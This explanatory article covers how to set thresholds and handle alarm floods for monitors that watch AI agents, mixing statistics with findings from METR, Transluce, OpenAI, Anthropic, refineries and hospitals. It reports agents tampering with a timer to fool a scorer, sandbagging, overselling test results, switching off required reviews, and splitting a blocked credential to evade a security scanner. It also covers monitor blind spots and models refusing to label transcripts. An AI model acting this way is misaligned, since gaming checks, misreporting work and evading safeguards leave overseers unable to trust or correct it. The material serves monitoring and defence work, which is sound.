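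That count has to come from ordinary traffic. In a test set where half the cases are real, a score might correspond to a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of ordinary replies are bad, the odds fall to 9 × 2/98, a probability of about 16%. If 0.1% are bad, the probability is 0.9%. The shop should check the reply at 16% and leave it alone at 0.9%, although the text and score are the same.

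### When reviewer hours are fixed

The looser setting takes more than five and a half hours of reading a day. If the shop's reviewer has only two hours, they can read 24 replies, so the 5% limit no longer determines which ones they read. They should read the 24 with the highest probabilities, which makes the 24th-highest probability the threshold.

If losses or reading times differ, the reviewer should start with the replies with the largest expected saving per minute. A 5% chance of stopping a £400 promise is worth £20, while a 30% chance of stopping a £40 promise is worth £12, so if both replies take five minutes to read, the reviewer should read the £400 one first.

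The manager can still use the cost rule to check whether two hours is enough. Going from 22 alarms to 67 would cost about £90 more in wages and prevent about £240 in losses, so the shop should pay for the extra hours if it can find someone to work them.

### Rare cases

The shop's base rate of 2% is higher than that of the behaviour many AI companies look for. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions, and 1,000 of them contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor with an 85% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises 850 real alarms and 49,950 false ones (5% of the 999,000 harmless sessions). Its precision is 850/50,800, or 1.7%.

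| Real cases per million sessions | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85,000 | 45,000 | 65% | 9.4% |
| 20,000 | 17,000 | 49,000 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 49,950 | 1.7% | 0.085% |

Reviewing 50,800 alarms at five minutes each would take one person about two years. Low precision alone does not prove that the threshold is wrong, however. At £2 an alarm, the company pays about £120 for each real case it finds, which is too much if a case costs £40 but very little if it could be a serious security breach.

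For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, or one harmless session in 1,175. This assumes the monitor would still catch 85% of real cases at the stricter threshold, which is unlikely. Such a low rate is also hard to confirm. By the 3/n rule for tests without errors, the company would need to run the monitor on about 3,500 sessions known to be harmless and see no alarms.

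### Many streams

False alarms also add up across streams. Suppose a company runs refund agents for 200 shops and watches each shop's replies as a separate stream of 1,000 observations a day, for a total of 200,000. If each stream has an average run length of 10,000 observations between false alarms, the company gets about 20 false alarms a day. With an average run length of 200,000, it gets about one a day.

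This reduction adds little delay. By Lorden's formula, the delay in detecting a change from 2% to 6% rises by only about a third, from 344 replies to 456. With a tuned threshold, the delay rises by the same 110 or so replies from a starting point of only about 160, but the increase is still less than three hours of traffic.

If one of the 200 agents really changes each week, the company would receive 140 false alarms for every real one at the first setting and 7 at the second. With a run length of 1.4 million, about half the alarms would be real, and detection would take roughly four and a half hours longer than at the first setting. An item monitor can't improve precision with such a small tradeoff, because it has to assess each reply separately, while a stream monitor can accumulate evidence over many replies.

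These averages assume that false alarms in different streams are unrelated. If all 200 streams use the same model judge, an update to the judge could set off most of them at once. The company would then have an alarm flood that month, even though the average is acceptable.

### Tests on transcripts of AI agents

The catch rate and false-alarm rate in the million-session example are close to measured rates. In October 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless runs and 1,676 with concerning behaviour. METR then had language models read the transcripts in chunks and rate each from 0 to 10.

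The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5% because they estimated they could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Some of the missed cases were surprisingly obvious. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the real time. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a score of 0 and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A threshold low enough to catch a run with the lowest possible score would flag every other run too.

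Precision on a test set such as MALT can be misleading. On MALT's 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and the 1,014 checked harmless runs, a monitor with METR's detection and false-alarm rates would raise about 90 real alarms and 51 false ones, for a precision of 64%. On a million sessions with 1,000 real cases, its precision would be 1.7%. METR warns that the dataset's label frequencies are not base rates, because its researchers had searched for suspicious scores and keywords. Even zero false alarms on the 1,014 harmless runs would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.3%, which is more than three times the 0.085% needed.

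The sandbagging result is also less reliable than the reward-hacking result. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so its researchers instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. They caution that these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking but only around 80% of the sandbagging. Better models may help less with sandbagging because some of it leaves little evidence in the transcript. METR had found that hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference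 for reward hacking.

Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have solved this, but they wanted to keep METR's wording. A company should count refusals separately, because otherwise a session the monitor refused to read looks the same as one where it found nothing wrong.

Performance can also fall on unfamiliar material. In the study by Quan and colleagues, the four strongest models with complete results had catch rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two sets of transcripts in which agents used tools, one of them MALT, than on the other material at the same threshold. These two sets also differ from the other material in several other ways, including length and type of task, so tool use may not be the cause. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports that training a small model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour mainly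 improved its detection of similar misbehaviour. A threshold chosen on one kind of session therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that errors matter less in a total if their rates are known. If a monitor has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, and it flags a share a of all sessions, then

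share of real cases = (a − f) / (c − f)

If a monitor has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flags 6.6% of sessions, the estimated share of sessions with the behaviour is (6.6 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 2%. The company can use this estimate to see whether an update has made the behaviour more common, even though it does not know which sessions contain it.

This works less well for rare behaviour. If the false-alarm rate is really 5.2% instead of 5%, a true share of 2% gives an estimate of 2.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true share of 0.1% gives an estimate of 0.35%, more than three times the true value. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best for behaviour that is fairly common or for a monitor whose false-alarm rate was recently measured on the same traffic.

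In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang and her colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, measured how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. They studied 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. They used a model judge to look for *overselling*, such as claiming that tests had passed without having run them, and *monitor evasion*, such as switching off a required review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

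| Severe cases, share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The difference between the two groups matters for setting a threshold because, with a catch rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one in four overselling alarms would be real among the SWE-chat sessions, but only about one in 60 at Transluce. A company that used a base rate from someone else's users could badly misjudge its reviewers' workload.

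Even within SWE-chat, the rate depends on who is in the sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for the agents to break. Sessions that require no review can't contain evasion. The researchers designed the judge to avoid false alarms about severe cases and counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. The published shares may therefore be too low, particularly since the judge had difficulty with agents that misled users by omission.

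### Second-stage checks

Reviewers can have a second monitor check the first monitor's alarms before anyone reads them. While refining the judge's instructions, the Transluce team had GPT-5.6 Sol check every case that the judge had called severe. For each case, the model had to write the best argument that the behaviour was absent, then decide whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and used them to rewrite the instructions.

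In the million-session example, suppose a second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. The reviewers would receive 765 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, and precision would rise from 1.7% to 23%. The overall catch rate would fall from 85% to 76.5%, because the second check discards some real cases and can't recover any that the first monitor missed. The first monitor should therefore have a looser threshold than it would on its own.

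The gain also depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the second also wrongly flags half of the transcripts that the first wrongly flagged, about 25,000 false alarms remain and precision is only 3%. Using a different model for the second monitor may help, but two models can still accept the same misleading explanation. Hall and Thompson describe how METR used AI agents to examine about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

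### OpenAI's internal alerts

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that its monitor for internal coding agents had examined tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

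If the total was 20 million sessions, the moderate alerts came from 1 in 20,000. There were about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly. By grading alerts by severity, a company can use different thresholds for different losses, in line with the cost rule.

A low alert count does not show that the monitor misses few real cases. If all 1,000 alerts were real, there would have been about 1,100 real cases at a catch rate of 90%, but 10,000 at a catch rate of 10%. OpenAI offered better evidence when it stated that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees mostly report what they notice, and behaviour that people notice easily is probably also easier for a monitor to detect.

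Later posts revealed some gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a security scanner blocked a login credential that an agent was trying to use. The agent split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low severity.

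A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. Alerts from the covered sessions could not have shown what happened in the others. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, even when there are no alarms.

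When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The cost rule can justify this. If a pause costs £10,000 and a breach would cost £10 million more than a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach is above 0.1%.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the system had four automated layers before the human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. These audits are more informative about misses than the number of alerts is.

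### Ranking cases for people to read

Instead of setting a threshold, a team can rank all sessions by score and read from the top until its time runs out. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) showed how much this can add to an automated report. The Anthropic researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. An automated agent tested these and two harmless models with about 700 different instructions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

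Bowman identified all five models correctly and found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores of individual transcripts were almost always right about the other two, but those transcripts had too little effect on the average because all five models also behaved badly in many unrelated ways.

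An average score can miss rare sabotage. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain clear sabotage and score 10, while the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The sabotage raises the average by less than 0.1, little more than the typical chance difference between two audits of the same model. But a person who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would probably see sabotage within minutes.

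This test was relatively easy because the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions openly. The researchers expect models that make subtle, deliberate mistakes to be much harder to catch. The test was harder than a normal audit in one respect, because even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. If they had behaved as well, the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

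Ranking keeps the reviewers' workload constant, while a threshold lets it vary with the traffic. If the new version of the shop's agent makes 60 bad promises a day, the looser threshold raises about 101 alarms, which would take more than eight hours to read. A reviewer who reads only the top 24 still finishes in two hours but leaves at least 36 bad promises unread. Because the workload stays the same, the shop would have to notice that a larger share of the 24 are real cases or wait for a stream alarm.

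Scores used for ranking must be in the right order and take enough different values, but they don't have to be accurate probabilities. METR's monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If 200 sessions all score 10, the order among them is arbitrary, but a second-stage check could rank them.

Ranking also takes time, because the reviewer has to wait for a batch of cases to compare. The delay is fine for an audit before a model's release or a daily look at harmless-seeming sessions, but too long for a refund the shop is about to pay. The shop could use a strict threshold to hold the most suspicious payments immediately and rank the other replies to read later.

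### Sampling the cases that raised no alarm

Neither method shows the reviewer the replies that scored low. To estimate misses, the shop has to have a person read a random sample of the replies that raised no alarm.

Suppose the reviewer reads ten such replies a day for five months, or 1,500 out of about 140,000, and finds three bad promises. That rate implies about 280 misses across all 140,000. If the monitor caught 2,700 bad promises in the same period, its catch rate was about 2,700/2,980, or 91%. With only three misses in the sample, the true rate could be from about 77% to 98%, but the shop had no estimate before sampling.

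Rare cases require far more reading. In the million-session example, the monitor raises no alarm on 949,200 sessions, including 150 real cases. A random sample of 1,000 of these sessions would contain none of the 150 about 85% of the time. Finding none would still be consistent with more than 2,800 misses and a catch rate as low as 23%. To show that the monitor catches at least half of the real cases, reviewers would need to read about 3,350 of these sessions without finding a miss.

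Reviewers can find more misses in the same hours by sampling some score ranges more heavily than others. Suppose 49,200 of the unflagged sessions have middling scores and contain 120 of the misses, while the other 900,000 have very low scores and contain 30. If reviewers read 2,000 sessions from the middle group, they should find about five misses. They would have read one session in 24.6, so multiplying five by 24.6 gives an estimate of 123 misses in that group. They should still read some of the lowest-scoring sessions, because otherwise they would never find a case like the altered clock, which the monitor scored 0.

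Reviewers' errors can outnumber the real misses. If a reviewer mistakes one harmless reply in 200 for a bad promise, a sample of 1,500 will contain about seven false misses alongside the three real ones. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. The shop should also mix the sampled replies, unlabeled, with ordinary alarms, because a reviewer who knows that a reply is probably harmless may read it less carefully.

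Random sampling finds only misses that a person can recognise from the record. A reviewer can compare a refund promise with the written policy, but METR expects that some sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse work than it could, leaves no trace in a transcript. Such a model may look like a weaker one, however many of its sessions people read. To detect the sandbagging, reviewers would have to compare the model's results across many tasks.

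## Preventing alarm floods: what process plants and hospitals learned

A reviewer can plan a day around 24 replies or a random sample only if alarms arrive at a fairly steady rate. But an update or a fault can set off hundreds at once. An *alarm flood* is more alarms than a person can handle in the time available. The American standard ISA 18.2 sets the threshold at ten or more per operator in ten minutes, according to *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, a Digital Refining article by the alarm-management supplier ProSys. At the shop's five minutes a reply, a reviewer would need 50 minutes to read ten alarms.

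### Milford Haven and Longford

On 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed Texaco and Gulf's jointly owned oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For several hours the operators received an alarm every two or three seconds, and several of them failed to notice liquid building up in a knock-out vessel, which separates liquid from waste gas before the gas burns at the flare. The vessel overfilled, and the resulting explosion caused damage that cost about £48 million to repair, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

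The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the explosion and counted 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before it. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on these alarms, which arrived on average every 2.3 seconds. Most of the system's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many only gave information, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones. The flood therefore hid the rising liquid, the problem the operators most needed to find.

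Fewer alarms might not have saved the plant. HSE's 1997 report also found that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so even an operator who picked out the right alarm could have misread the situation. HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable and limiting alarms to as many as an operator can effectively monitor. It also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. This is another reason for the shop to have its fixed rule against refunds larger than the order, which works even when no reviewer has time to look.

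At Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, operators were used to 300 or 400 alarms a day. After one incident, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. The plant exploded on 25 September 1998, killing two people and injuring eight, and Melbourne lost its gas supply for two weeks, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) point out in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that Longford habitually ran beyond its alarm limits. When a plant runs that way, operators can no longer take an alarm as a sign that something unusual has happened.

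### The HSE survey and the limits that followed

HSE commissioned a survey to find out whether other plants had the same problems as Milford Haven. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) described the project in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, and HSE published the full results as Contract Research Report 166/1998. The researchers visited 15 chemical and power plants, surveyed 96 control-room operators and reviewed the literature. They concluded that the problems were widespread and preventable.

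The survey became the main basis of EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Its third edition (2013) recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives the industry average as two to four every ten minutes. The current fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has tables for both measures.

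ISA 18.2 dates from 2009, and its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard IEC 62682 grew out of it and is now in its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with its own guide, so agreement among the three documents does not independently confirm the limits.

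The survey recorded how plants worked and what operators thought of their alarms. Locating a precise limit would have required an experiment that raised the alarm rate until operators began to fail. A simulation by Hollywell and Marshall in 1994 suggested that control-room staff could comfortably read 15 messages a minute if they had nothing else to do, which is 150 times EEMUA's rate for steady operation. But operators also have to diagnose the cause of an alarm and respond to it while running the plant.

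The shop should therefore derive its own limit from the time a review takes. If each review takes five minutes, a reviewer with no other duties can handle two alarms in ten minutes. If investigating a suspicious agent session takes an hour, even EEMUA's rate of one alarm every ten minutes would be six times too high.

Even when the average is acceptable, people may be unable to deal with the alarm that matters. Hunter and colleagues note that alarm-counting software gives little insight into where an operator struggles to respond. They developed a checklist of 35 statements for each critical alarm, covering whether an operator can notice it, keep it in view as others arrive, find the cause, plan a response and carry it out. Early trials suggested that the checklist takes about 15 minutes per alarm. The shop could test the same steps by replaying an old flood with one bad promise planted in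 it and recording whether, and how quickly, a reviewer stops the payment.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Hospitals have this problem all day. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports 31 days of alarms from bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units, which had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

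Specialists compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were still not useful because the episodes were too short to need treatment.

A more accurate sensor would remove false alarms about rhythms that never occurred, but it would still report the brief episodes, because they are real. To remove alarms for brief episodes, a hospital has to decide how long an episode must last before the monitor alerts a nurse, much as the shop has to choose a tolerance for harmless changes in its agent.

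### Removing alarms and setting priorities

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires every alarm to be useful and relevant to the operator and to have a defined response. Human Factors 101 concludes that a signal with no definable response should not be an alarm. The shop can therefore write the expected response beside each type of alarm. For an out-of-policy promise, the reviewer might stop the payment and correct the reply. If the only response to a new greeting is to close the alert, the greeting belongs in a log.

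The rule could remove many alarms. At a fertiliser plant studied in 1983, only 7% led to any action. But people may disagree about which alarms to keep. Atkinson asked qualified operators to rate alarms in a realistic simulator, using a questionnaire from EEMUA's guide with five categories from "action" to "nuisance". Operators in the same scenario faced the same alarms in the same context.

Agreement among the operators was very low, at 0.175 for 13 operators in one scenario and 0.196 for six in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. All 13 operators said that one alarm called for action. For another alarm, five chose action, three chose a check, four chose only noting it, and one called it a nuisance. The measure tends to be low when most items get similar ratings, as many did here, but the operators still disagreed too much about the second alarm for one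 person's opinion to decide whether to remove it.

EEMUA's guide also combines the ratings into a usefulness score, with a target below 2.0. Bransby and Jenkinson described the weights behind the score as "fairly arbitrary", and the guide's first edition said the target was based on industrial experience, not theory. Atkinson found that later editions dropped these warnings but kept the target. A team that sets limits for an AI monitor should record where each number came from, or a rough guess may become a standard.

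Some of what remains after this pruning is more urgent than the rest. EEMUA's methods set priorities by both how serious the consequence could be and how soon it will come. The shop can use the cost rule to work out how much it can expect to save by reading a reply, but a deadline can change the order. If the expected saving is £40 for each of two replies, but one payment leaves in ten minutes and the other leaves tomorrow, the reviewer should read the reply about the earlier payment now.

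A common guideline is to give about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Keeping the high-priority group small matters more than the exact shares. If most alarms are high priority, as at Milford Haven, the label does not help anyone choose what to do next.

### Deadbands and delay timers

A *deadband* stops one borderline condition from setting off the same alarm repeatedly. It uses one limit to start an alarm and a lower one to clear it. Suppose the shop's monitor raises an alarm when it flags more than 8% of recent replies, and successive readings are 7.9%, 8.1%, 7.8%, 8.2%, 7.9% and 8.1%. The reviewer gets three alarms with a single limit, but only one if the alarm doesn't clear until the rate falls below 7%.

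The deadband doesn't delay the first alarm, but it can hide a second problem that begins before the first alarm clears. If the share has fallen to 7.5% and a new fault pushes it back to 9%, no new alarm sounds. The monitor can avoid this by raising another alarm at a higher limit, or when the flagged replies shift to a different topic.

A *delay timer* raises an alarm only if a condition lasts for a set time. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context*, observed 1,214 alarms during 200 hours on a ward. They calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the alarms that staff ignored or that achieved nothing, and a 19-second delay two-thirds. Because they applied the delays to alarms already recorded, their figures don't show how later alarms would have affected patients.

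For an AI monitor, the timer can count readings instead of seconds. Suppose the shop checks a supplier's web page every hour, and a loading error makes an unchanged price look wrong on 5% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that three particular checks in a row are all wrong is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

An alarm that sounded after every wrong reading would give a false alarm once every 20 checks on average. Requiring three wrong readings in a row would reduce that to about once every 8,400 checks, or roughly once a year.

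Errors often persist, though. If a faulty page layout causes the wrong reading, the next check will probably be wrong too. Suppose each wrong reading has an 80% chance of leading to another. Then the chance of three in a row is

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, or 3.2%

The timer has removed only about a third of the 5%, instead of almost all of it. More checks in quick succession would not help much, because they would all run into the same fault. The shop should space the checks further apart than a typical error lasts, or have a different program read the page.

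The timer also delays real alarms. If a single check detects a real price change 90% of the time, a monitor that needs three detections in a row takes 3.7 checks on average, compared with 1.1 without the timer. If each check detects the change only half the time, the timer raises the average from 2 checks to 14, because every miss resets the count to zero. Page's cumulative sum suits such weak evidence better.

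Delay timers are no use for item alarms about the refund agent. Each reply goes to a different customer, so a bad promise is just as bad even if the next two replies are correct.

### Grouping, suppression and shelving

Plant designers usually set alarm limits for normal operation. When a plant shuts down, flows stop and temperatures fall, so hundreds of readings can cross their limits for the same reason. According to Digital Refining, the first alarm or two indicate the cause and most of the later ones are redundant. If a second fault develops meanwhile, its alarms appear in the same list and look no different from the rest.

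Shared templates can have the same effect on AI monitors. Suppose the company with refund agents in 200 shops has two reviewers, who normally receive 20 alarms an hour. An engineer changes the opening line in every agent's reply template to "Good news, we're here to sort out your refund!" The monitor classifies this as a promise and raises 4,000 alarms in an hour. If each alarm takes five minutes to read, the two reviewers would need about 21 working days to get through them.

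*Grouping by cause* would combine these alarms into one, with a count, a start time and a few examples. The monitor could group replies that contain the same new sentence and came from the same template version. Both criteria are better than embedding distance, which can be small between a promise and its negation. Time alone is also a poor criterion, since an unrelated fault could begin in the same hour.

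Suppose 30 of the 4,000 replies also contain real out-of-policy promises. If the reviewers read a random sample of 100, they have a 47% chance of seeing none of the 30. The monitor should instead remove the new line from a copy of each reply and score the copy. Any reply whose copy still exceeds the threshold gets its own alarm, and the others stay in the group. Reviewers should still read a few of the grouped replies, in case the new line changes the meaning of what follows.

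Comparing a new alarm flood with earlier ones can help identify causes that have occurred before. *Pattern Matching of Alarm Flood Sequences by a Modified Smith–Waterman Algorithm* (Cheng, Izadi and Chen, 2013) adapts a method that biologists use to align DNA. The method adds points for matching alarms and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. Suppose an earlier flood went "pump stopped, low flow, high level, high pressure", and today's is the same except that "door open" appears in the middle. With one point for a match and half a point off for a gap, the two floods score 3.5 out of a possible 4. The adapted version also tolerates swapped alarms if they came close together, because their exact order may be accidental.

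*Advances in Alarm Data Analysis with a Practical Application to Online Alarm Flood Classification* (Lucke et al., 2019) addresses the harder task of classifying an alarm flood while it is still under way. The company could store each past flood with its confirmed cause and show reviewers the closest match to the current one. An unfamiliar fault may have no good match, so the monitor should be able to report "no match" instead of always suggesting a cause.

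*Suppression by operating state* blocks alarms that are expected in a particular state. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump is running but not while it is switched off, so a rule can allow the alarm only when the pump is on, perhaps after it has run for ten seconds. The refund company could likewise set its monitor to suppress alarms about the approved opening line during a planned release.

The suppression should cover only that line. If the company suppressed every alarm during releases, it would have no alarms when semantic changes are most likely. Plants have the same problem. Digital Refining repeats a common estimate, without giving its source, that 70% of plant incidents happen during start-up or shutdown, when suppression rules are most active. EEMUA includes an example hazard study for suppression, in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and the alarms it proposes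 to hide.

*Shelving* means that a person temporarily hides an alarm. When the flood begins, a reviewer could shelve alarms about the opening line for four hours while an engineer updates the baseline. The monitor should record who shelved them and why, show that record to the next shift, and restore the alarms automatically after the four hours. Without an expiry time, a reviewer could forget to restore the alarms and leave the monitor partly switched off for months. The monitor should still log shelved alarms so that someone can search for cases that arrived in the meantime.

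### What happened after the alarms fell

Hospitals have cut alarms sharply with measures of this kind. Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor Alarm Fatigue*, reported a 43% fall in critical monitor alarms on a 15-bed unit after staff revised the default settings and trained nurses to adjust them for each patient. Whalen, Covelle and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, reported that audible alarms on a Boston ward fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Staff there had stopped many heart-rate warnings that cleared by themselves and upgraded the important ones to alarms that a nurse had to attend to.

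The Boston team found no harm from missed events during the trial, but a short trial on one ward could easily miss a rare disaster. Neither trial had a randomly chosen comparison ward, so other changes may account for part of the reductions.

Results from control rooms are less encouraging. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues argue in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that reducing the number of alarms succeeds only if operators perform better. They cite a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita of an advanced display that removed 80% of alarms. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. A 1985 comparison of alarm systems also did not show that logical alarm reduction improved performance.

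Stanton and colleagues think the missing alarms had been useful. An alarm that calls for no action can still show an operator how a disturbance is spreading, and without it the operator has to look for that information elsewhere. This is plausible, but the 1989 study cannot isolate the effect of the missing alarms, because the new display also changed how alarms looked. Sanquist and Fujita themselves suggested that the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis.

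Stanton and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 45 volunteers. Each volunteer sorted on-screen messages into four kinds of target alarm and everything else. When there was time, they also compared pairs of rotated figures. The messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. Volunteers detected targets less well at one message a second than at either slower rate. The share of targets made no significant difference.

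With only 15 people at each share, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also removed no useful information, so it does not test the explanation for the disappointing control-room results. It does suggest that the speed of a flood can do harm even when the proportion of irrelevant alarms is the same. A monitor that lets reviewers work through a stored queue at their own pace avoids part of that harm, as long as nothing in the queue is urgent.

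Stanton and colleagues recommend defining alarms better at the start and showing them side by side instead of in a scrolling list. The refund company could give its reviewers a grid with a row for each shop and a column for each type of alarm. A new template would light up one column in all 200 rows, while a mistake in one shop's policy document would light up several cells in a single row. Reviewers wouldn't see these patterns if the monitor deleted repeated alerts. With the grid and a searchable log, they could still find the information without having to acknowledge 4,000 separate alerts.

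### Where the analogy with plants fails

An engineer knows why flow falls when a pump stops and can write a rule to suppress the resulting low-flow alarm. An AI monitor's score has no such fixed cause, since a new greeting, a wrongful promise and an update to the model judge can all raise it. A rule for grouping AI alarms is therefore a guess about their cause, and the company should test it with paired edits before relying on it.

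Plant alarms also have responses that someone can write down in advance, such as closing a valve or starting a spare pump. If the company applied HSE's rule strictly to an AI agent, it might delete alarms about behaviour nobody has seen before, because the right response isn't known yet. The written response for those alarms could be to investigate for 20 minutes, then pause the agent if the reviewer still can't explain what it did.

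Oversight monitors also differ from plant alarm systems in that fixing the cause of repeated alarms may not resolve every case. Restarting a stopped pump may clear all 50 alarms it caused, but correcting a template that wrongly promised refunds to 4,000 customers protects only future customers. The company still has to decide what to do about each promise it has already made. One grouped alarm is enough to find the cause, but the monitor has to keep a complete list of the cases in the group.

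Unlike pumps, agents and customers can also adapt to alarm rules. An agent like the one that split a login credential to get past OpenAI's scanner, or a customer trying to manipulate an agent, could exploit a quiet period during releases or a category of alarms that reviewers often shelve. The company should therefore keep its checks on payments and permissions running at all times, even if reviewers have shelved everything else.

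## How false alarms affect reviewers' trust and attention

Even when reviewers have time to read every alarm, they may stop reading carefully if most turn out to be harmless. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Reviewers can also trust a monitor so much that they overlook problems it misses.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means taking no action while it is silent. A reviewer at the shop complies by reading a flagged reply and stopping the payment if the promise is bad, and relies on the monitor by letting unflagged replies go out unread.

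If reviewers were perfectly rational, compliance would depend on precision, which is 27% at the shop's looser threshold. Reliance would depend on the share of unflagged replies that are harmless, which is 931 of 933, or 99.8%. Extra false alarms lower precision but barely change the harmless share, so they should make reviewers slower to act on alarms. Misses lower the harmless share, so they should make reviewers spend more time checking unflagged replies themselves. Checking one day's unflagged replies at the shop would take about 78 hours, so the reviewer has to rely on the monitor whether or not it is accurate.

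### Laboratory experiments on the cry-wolf effect

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The others responded to all the alarms or to none.

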